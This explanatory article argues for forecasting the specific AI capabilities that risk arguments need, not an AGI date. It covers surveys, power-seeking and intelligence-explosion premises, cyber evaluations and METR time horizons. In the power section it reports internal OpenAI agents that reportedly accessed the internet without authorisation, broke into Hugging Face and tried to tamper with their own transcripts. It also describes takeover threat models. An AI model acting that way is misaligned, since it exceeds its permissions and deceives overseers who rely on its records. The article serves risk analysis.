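# Forecasting the AI capabilities that risk arguments depend on, instead of a date for AGI

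## Why forecasters began to replace the AGI date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though the field has never agreed on a definition. For a long time, the usual question about the future of AI was when AGI would arrive. Since about 2020, and especially since 2025, many forecasters have asked narrower questions, such as when AI will finish a programming job that takes a skilled person a week, or when an AI company could do without its human programmers. An event like these, described clearly enough for people to forecast its date, is a milestone. Much of the demand for dates comes from people who think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and want to know how long there is to prepare. They need forecasts of the events they fear, but forecasts of "AGI" often date a different event.

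A forecast of AGI and an argument about its dangers may refer to different systems. Suppose one person forecasts AGI by 2030, meaning an AI that does most office work, and another argues that AGI could seize control of a country, meaning a system that out-plans governments. Together, these claims support the conclusion that the danger arrives by 2030 only if AI good enough for office work can also out-plan governments, or will very soon lead to AI that can. That premise may be true, but it needs its own argument and its own probability. To use invented numbers, someone who gives the office-work AI a 60% chance of existing by 2030, and the stronger system a 25% chance of existing by then if the office-work AI does, should give the stronger system a 15% chance overall.

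This mismatch, where a forecast and a risk argument use one word for two different things, is the referent gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions of AGI in use. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work, another to set and pursue complex goals without a human specifying the methods, and a third to automate nearly all of AI research. They point out that a system could meet the economic definition and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. An AI that falls short of every definition might also be dangerous if someone used it to plan a cyberattack or work on a pathogen. So some dangers may arrive before the AGI date and others after it.

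Even with a single definition of AGI, there is more than one date to forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when products widely include it and when it visibly changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

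The proposed solution is to forecast the capability that the risk argument relies on. In the example, this means dropping "AGI" and estimating when an AI could out-plan a government. Few people would know how to observe that ability in advance, so in practice forecasters pick a capability that would come earlier. This brings back the extra premise, though in a form that is easier to see and debate.

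### How far wording moves a date

The best-known evidence that wording matters comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,714 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

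Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The year in which the averaged curve reaches 50% is the median forecast, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. (It need not be the likeliest single year. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a scenario of superhuman AI, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later, since the possible delays stretch much further than the possible surprises.) Grace's group had put the same pair of questions to researchers in 2016 and 2022, so there are three rounds to compare:

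| Survey year | Median for all tasks | Median for all occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can presumably do nearly every job, and the two dates should almost coincide. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates differ. Only the question about tasks began by asking respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. In an earlier preprint under the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues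 (2024) also guessed that respondents picture physical work when they hear "occupation" but not "task", and that some took full automation to require actual adoption, contrary to the instruction.

That last guess looks plausible, because expert readers have since made the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues, whose review devotes a chapter to why definitions matter, describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, a reading its wording rules out. They also define high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical person. The second definition sets a much lower bar and comes from a different survey.

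Some of the variation in forecast dates comes from how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the median for all tasks was 17 years away. When they fixed the years and asked for probabilities, it was 34. That difference is larger than the survey's most prominent finding, that the all-tasks date had moved 13 years closer since 2022. The shift is real in the sense that both surveys used the same wording, and even the framing that produced the later date put it sooner than the 2022 forecast did. But someone who quotes 2047 as the year researchers expect "AGI" could quote 2116 with nearly as much justification.

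Other differences in wording describe different events, so their dates should differ. People use "AGI" both for AI that could automate 90% of the tasks humans are paid to do and for AI that could automate 99% of them. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds of reaching the first level within 25 years and the second within 50.

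Later surveys have not settled on a date either. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and published it as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with "sooner than we thought" in the headline. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the spring 2026 round, in which the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The poll defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because this definition excludes physical tasks, one might have expected an earlier date than the 2047 of the 2023 survey,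 where "every task" includes jobs such as wiring a house.

Part of the explanation is that the 2050 date is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the midpoint only if it does. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The experts' 75% point, under the same condition, was 2065, which corresponds to an unconditional chance of about 60%. A straight line between the two points puts the unconditional even-odds year in the late 2050s, most of a decade after the headline date. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

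The panel's question also has an odd rule for resolution, which means deciding by stated criteria whether a forecast event has happened. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it has, so the experts were forecasting a future vote. There is a sensible reason for this, since nobody can test an AI against every desk job in the economy, but it invites misreading. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), criticised an earlier question in which panellists estimated what share of the panel would pick each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030. The institute had published the estimated shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. But everyone could expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid progress" without anyone giving it a 23% chance. The institute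 has since corrected the wording. The 2026 article also contains two definitions of AGI. A footnote sets the bar at "top human performance", well above the 90th percentile in the main text.

In the same round, the panel also answered a much narrower question: when will an AI succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more? The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. This question can be resolved without a vote, using a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), though success on the benchmark may not be much evidence of danger.

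### From transformative AI to automated research

The first influential substitute was "transformative AI" (TAI). Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His colleague Ajeya Cotra made it the target of a quantitative model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She used estimates of the human brain's computing power, among other anchors, to estimate how much computation training such a system might take, and then projected when that much would be available. Her median was around 2050, though she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that presented the work, that the numbers were still very much in flux.

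The term "transformative AI" defines AI by the size of its effect instead of its similarity to humans. This removed much of the argument over what counts as intelligence, and it allowed for AI that transforms the economy without being general. But the definition specifies little about what the system can do. An effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution depends on laws, investment and public acceptance as well as on the AI, and people may recognise it only when it is well under way, which is late for anyone who wants a warning.

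In August 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* moved the target of the forecast from the effect to one capability that could cause it. Karnofsky called this capability PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It means one or more AI systems that can do essentially everything humans now do to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky chose the name partly to avoid the "baggage" of the AGI debate, arguing that something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history. On this argument, innovation depends on how many minds work on it, and the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves, and the copies could work on making better and cheaper PASTA systems, so new ideas would lead to more researchers, who would produce more ideas. Such systems could be dangerous because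 developers train them largely by trial and error and understand little of what goes on inside them. A system that scores well whenever its work gives it control of more electricity might end up pursuing electricity for its own sake, and people might not notice until it was powerful.

With PASTA, the forecast and the risk argument were finally about the same system, though the match was loose. The definition covers an AI that takes over every research job, whether it speeds science up by 10% or a hundredfold, but only the hundredfold speedup would produce the explosion Karnofsky describes. Being able to do research also doesn't imply that an AI has objectives of its own. Karnofsky says that depends on the details.

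By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years, and forecasters narrowed the target again, from science in general to AI research in particular. They chose AI research because automating it would produce better AI, and so start Karnofsky's loop, before machines could run a chemistry laboratory. Research staff at an AI company write and repair code, choose which ideas to test on scarce computing hardware, and run the experiments, which involves setting up training runs, spotting faults and interpreting the results. AI was already good at coding, and AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a chain of actions with little supervision, had begun to do much of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore built *AI 2027* around milestones such as an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers, and Cotra has since proposed separate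 milestones for automated research. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey that asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much automated research would accelerate AI progress and how that would affect society.

Naming specific capabilities can show whether forecasters disagree about AI or only about what a phrase means. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Late that year, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, listed what such an AI should be able to automate: essentially all of AI research, the remote part of research in most other sciences, and the vast majority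 of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The author gave the prediction, read this way, about a 6% chance, while Anthropic's wording suggested roughly 50%, so the two sides still disagreed about AI once the terms were clear.

The Redwood author expected automated AI research to be the easiest item to check, at least for employees of AI companies. Outsiders would find it harder, since a company may use its best system internally for months before releasing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also forecast the share of code that AI would write, which anyone could count. The same author objected that this share has no clear relation to how much more useful work gets done, since AI can write most of the lines while engineers speed up only modestly. A newer milestone may therefore be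 no clearer than "AGI", either because it is hard to observe or because it is easy to observe but has little to do with the danger.

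## Which capability each danger argument needs

One way to check whether a milestone has much to do with a danger is to list the premises of the argument for that danger and find the one about what AI can do. The lists below do this for three common arguments: that AI will improve itself faster than people can respond, that AI systems will take power from humans, and that people will use AI to carry out devastating attacks. In each list, the premise in italics names the capability that a forecast can date.

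### AI that does AI research

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the first argument to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument depends on very little of Good's definition, since a machine that was good only at designing AI could start the same process.

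Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a current version, which comes down to four premises:

1. *AI becomes able to do the work of expert AI researchers, at about the running cost of today's systems.*
2. AI companies then have a far larger research workforce, which builds better AI, which makes the workforce larger and better again.
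3. This loop overcomes obstacles such as the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and compresses years of progress into months or less.
4. Society cannot adapt to AI that improves so fast, or cannot keep control of it.

The running cost matters because the argument depends on how many AI systems can do research at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about the third premise.

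The fourth premise covers several kinds of harm. Ord expects faster AI research to speed up dangerous capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or public deliberation. Bigger jumps between successive models would also leave less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems, and one AI with bad objectives could corrupt all its successors. Chan and colleagues add that a state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Most of the other harm comes from AI that escapes control or helps attackers, which an explosion would bring forward but which could also happen without one.

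### AI that takes power

The clearest example of a definition built from a risk argument comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked what an AI would need to be like for people to lose control of the world to it, and gave the answer a name, "APS systems", for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

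1. *It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.*
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
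6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The argument needs each part of the definition. An AI has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military, business and political strategy. An AI without this capability would gain little power if it tried.

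Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a planner may have a reason to acquire it even if nobody gave it power as a goal. MuZero, a program that learns to play board games and video games, is a planner in this sense. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request is a planner only if it chose what to write in order to advance an objective.

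An AI has strategic awareness if the model of the world it uses to plan covers what would happen if it gained or kept power over people. Roughly, it can predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, lacks strategic awareness because it models only a Go board.

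Carlsmith says explicitly that none of this requires AGI. It doesn't require automated AI research either, which is only one of the powerful tasks on the list. An AI could qualify through persuasion and political strategy alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, imagined such a case in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), in which a single very smart AI costs a million dollars a day to run and becomes the power behind a political faction. The faction might need only one copy, while the explosion argument needs thousands, which no company could afford to run at that price.

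An incident at OpenAI involved some of the same abilities. The company had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work separately on hacking tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. Doing this took planning in the real world, and the tampering suggests some awareness that people would check. The incident doesn't show that the agents could outdo the best human hackers, or that they understood power well enough to seek it more widely. But the agents did this while OpenAI still needed human researchers. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some debugging problems from the company's research that its experienced staff could solve.

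It is hard to say how much more capable AI would have to become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception, situational awareness (an AI's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances) and the ability to copy itself among the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control, but notes that experts disagree about which combination or level would be enough. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems is also imprecise and deliberately fairly undemanding, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

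A forecast of APS systems would also settle only the first of the six premises. Carlsmith gave that premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%, which implies that even if APS systems became feasible by 2070, the chance of catastrophe by then was only about 8%. (Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.)

### AI that helps attackers

The misuse argument needs neither an AI with objectives nor one that can improve itself:

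1. *AI gives people the kind of help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon that they could otherwise get only from experts.*
2. Some people who want to do great harm lack mainly this expertise.
3. They get access to the AI and past its safeguards.
4. Defenders fail to adapt in time, and the attack is catastrophic.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that the AI in such a case may have little autonomy and be working exactly as its makers intended. They also warn against treating every disaster as existential. A cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals and power stations would be terrible, but most people would survive and could rebuild. An argument for extinction must also explain why recovery would fail.

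The best evidence that dangerous help can arrive before automated research comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners to help them secure their software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in hacking ability. It also concluded that the model could not yet accelerate AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

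Other organisations confirmed much of the leap. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, tested the model on expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. No AI could do any of these before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first AI to complete the takeover, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all attempts, and the next best model averaged 16. However, the simulation had no defenders fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute had given the model access to the network. The result is evidence that the model can take over small, weakly defended networks,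 but only weak evidence about whether it could do the same to a well-defended bank.

Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. People often lump the two skills together as hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

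The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, which its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in writing exploits was large, but that the advance in finding flaws might be mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

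Biology followed a similar order, with more uncertainty. In June 2026 Anthropic began treating Mythos 5, the next model, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background. It judged that the model fell short of a second threshold, for new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, but was much less sure of this than before. It also judged the model much worse at AI research than its own engineers. Anthropic reached the same three judgements about Mythos 5.1. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, but most of the work still depended on people.

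The capability premise of the misuse argument already holds for attacks on weakly defended networks, and probably for some known weapons, while AI research still needs humans. The conclusion could still be false, because access controls may keep attackers out and defenders can use the same skill to repair software first. But anyone who waited for AGI before worrying about misuse would have waited too long. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the AI industry, thought Mythos Preview was probably not AGI, but he called the question a red herring in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* because AI can do harm without being AGI.

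### Four tests for a milestone

The three arguments suggest four questions to ask about any milestone:

1. Does it mean the same thing in the forecast and in the argument?
2. Does the danger need the milestone, or follow from it?
3. Can anyone tell when it has happened?
4. Does it come early enough to act on?

A milestone should mean the same thing in a forecast as in the danger argument, and "AI that can do AI research" can easily fail this test. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated ideas, tested them and wrote up the results in a paper that reviewers for a workshop at a leading conference approved. On a loose reading, that system did AI research. But the explosion argument needs AI that can replace the staff of a leading company, and one workshop paper is a long way from that. A forecaster who had the paper in mind could be right about the date and still tell us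 almost nothing about the explosion.

If a danger requires a milestone, it can't arrive before the milestone does. If a milestone is sufficient for the danger, the danger arrives then or soon after. Necessary milestones are therefore useful for reassurance, since people still have time until one is reached, while sufficient milestones are useful as alarms. Carlsmith aimed for a necessary threshold and doubted that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient. The milestones also depend on the danger, since an intelligence explosion requires automated research and a cyberattack does not.

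Some milestones describe the effects of AI rather than the capabilities that produce them. Carlsmith objected to forecasting "transformative AI" for risk arguments because AI that disempowered everyone would count as transformative, which makes the transformation "the result, not the cause". Kokotajlo made a similar objection to measuring AI progress by economic growth. Better AI could cause both faster growth and a loss of human control, but these could depend on different abilities and take different amounts of time, so either might come first. Kokotajlo gave the example of European colonialism. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850, so anyone relying on growth figures to detect the shift in power would have been more than a century late.

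It can be hard to observe when an AI reaches a milestone. Outsiders may learn of it late. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Even insiders may be unsure. Anthropic says its best models now score near the maximum on many of its most objective tests, so it relies increasingly on staff impressions and on trends that are visible only afterwards. METR (2026) reviewed the company's earlier case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and found that the staff survey behind it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it worded the questions. METR agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of other evidence. Giving a capability a more specific name doesn't necessarily help. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that experts who agree that a capability matters may still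 disagree about which abilities it includes.

The deadline for preventing an AI catastrophe may fall before the day it happens. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls this deadline the "point of no return", the day when people who want to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. After that day the outcome is more or less fixed, even if nothing visible happens for years.

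Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a company has built a superhuman AI and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to make such an AI safe, and there isn't enough time to persuade rivals not to release their own versions. In another, many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that limiting them is politically impossible. In the third, AI is good at very little except persuasion, but people have used it to make public debate so tribal that no government will take the risks seriously. No AI has taken over in any of these cases, and the last two don't require anything close to AGI.

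One objection is that influence rarely vanishes on a particular day. Institutions might hand one decision after another to AI, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe, until people could no longer realistically take them back. Kokotajlo accepted that the loss of influence might be gradual and might already have begun. In that case, the useful question about a milestone is which responses would still be possible after it. If an international agreement takes three years to negotiate, a milestone one year before the point of no return is too late for the agreement, though it may leave time for a company to delay a release.

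The last two tests often conflict. Economic growth is easy to measure but may change too late, while the early signs of a loss of control may be too ambiguous to convince anyone. Kokotajlo preferred a vague measure of the right thing to a precise measure of the wrong one, and forecasters can work to make a vague measure more precise.

### An AI that can code but cannot plan

An AI could have the capabilities that one danger argument needs but lack those that another needs. For example, an AI might write any program as well as the best engineers, and much faster, once someone describes what the program should do, but have no ability outside programming. It could not run a business, predict how people will react to it, or work out what it could do with more influence. Someone who had forecast the full automation of coding would still say the milestone had arrived.

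The takeover argument does not apply to this AI because it has no strategic awareness, so it cannot see that power over people would be useful. It may have advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, since his list includes engineering and hacking, and it may plan its work on a large program much as MuZero plans its moves in a game. However, Carlsmith allows several interacting systems to count as one. If someone connected this AI to another that understood politics but could barely program, the pair might qualify.

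The misuse argument applies to cyberattacks, because a human can supply the plan. A criminal group could choose the target, decide what to steal, and ask the AI for each exploit as needed. The AI would help a beginner less than Mythos Preview might, since the beginner would have to work out the order of the steps. It would do little for someone trying to make a biological weapon, because that takes knowledge and laboratory skills that code does not replace.

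An intelligence explosion requires AI that can take over all the work of AI research, because the loop in the second premise does not start if AI does only the coding. Suppose that coding takes up half of a research team's working time (an invented figure). If AI reduced that time to zero, the team could do at most twice as much research, and it would get this boost only once. Using its better AI to build an even better coder would save no more time, because coding would already take none. People would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. They could try more ideas and choose less carefully, but every experiment uses scarce computing hardware.

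The boost could still matter, because a team that works twice as fast may reach the remaining milestones sooner. The explosion argument also needs this milestone, since automated AI research includes coding, but reaching it does not establish that an explosion will follow. METR criticised Anthropic's case on Opus 4.6 for missing a similar possibility, that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. If that happened, a forecaster who waited for full automation before giving a warning might have much less time left than expected.

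## Task length as a measure of AI agents

A company is likely to automate its coding gradually, so forecasters look for ways to measure progress. The most widely used measure is the length of the programming tasks that an AI can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it, however long the AI takes.

In a 2023 blog post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed grading AI by human working time. He called a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t. A one-minute AGI would beat experts given a minute to answer questions about a short passage of text, and a one-month AGI would beat experts given a month to write a large piece of software. People who disagree about whether an AI is "AGI" might still agree that it falls between a one-hour and a one-day AGI.

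METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) turned a similar idea into a measurement. METR had noticed that AI agents often had the skills for each step of a project but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence. It therefore measured an AI's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by the AI with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. This measure is narrower than Ngo's scale because METR's tasks come mostly from software work. It is also more lenient because the AI only has to complete the task, not beat an expert at it.

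### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its results, sets out the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark as a pass or a fail. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can from the same instructions that the AI gets. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person affects less. If METR has no usable timings, an expert estimates the length.
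3. It gives the AI tools, such as the ability to run code, and has it attempt each task several times. Staff review suspicious successes for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Alexander Barry of METR gives its formula in a research note of March 2026, which simplifies to:

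p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) is a positive number that controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Because the model fits success against the logarithm of human time, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β, whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

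For each AI, METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of a puzzle don't dominate the result. To find the length of task at which the AI succeeds with some other probability p, one can solve the formula for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, and at 99% it equals 1/99.

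### One model with three horizons

In November 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for coding, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (162 minutes) and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Substituting these figures into the formula gives 30 = 162 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.82. The 99% horizon is then 162 × (1/99)^(1/0.82), or roughly 0.6 minutes. The model's horizon therefore ranges from about 36 seconds to nearly three hours, depending on how reliable it has to be. The curve also gives the model a 29% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so it can be expected to complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

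The 36-second figure is an extrapolation from the curve, and METR has never measured it. If the 80% horizon were 31 minutes instead of 30, the extrapolation would give 40 seconds. Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of the method at METR, has explained why nobody can measure a 99% horizon with the present tasks. It would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and METR has 228 in total. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were impossible to pass, every AI would have a 99% horizon of zero.

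Different dangers require different levels of reliability. Mythos Preview took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which might be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. A company that wants AI to run its research unsupervised needs much higher reliability, since one unnoticed mistake can ruin the work that follows. Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only when reliability is above 98%.

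Trying again also helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because the chance of success varies from task to task. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where more attempts would help.

### The trend from 2025 to late 2026

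In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could manage tasks of perhaps a second in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, could manage tasks of about an hour. Extending that trend gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Recent growth has been about twice as fast, though many forecasts still use the seven-month figure.

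In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR had timed humans on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The table shows 50% horizons on both sets, along with later measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | 95% interval, version 1.1 |
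|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
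| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | – | 16 h or more | – |

The version 1.1 figures for models up to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

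Over the period since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days with either set of tasks, but this comparison reuses the old estimates for models from before 2023. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the original tasks and 131 days with version 1.1. For models since 2024, it was 109 and 89 days, respectively.

In February 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, the longest yet, but the 95% interval ran from less than a working day to more than a working week. METR calculates such intervals by drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve to each sample, and taking the middle 95% of the results. Cotra, who worked at METR by then, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12 hours literally. She pointed out that the benchmark had few very long tasks and that the best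 models could already do most of it.

Opus 4.6 also shows how much a forecast can depend on the required reliability. Its 12-hour horizon was for a 50% success rate, and Barry's figures imply that its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. The 12-hour figure therefore does not contradict the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which did not expect 80% success on eight-hour tasks until 2028 or 2030.

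METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, so the chart could no longer show how much better a stronger model was.

METR responded with a new set of tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement, on which the models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double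 roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if they double every seven months.

### Why the exact figure is uncertain

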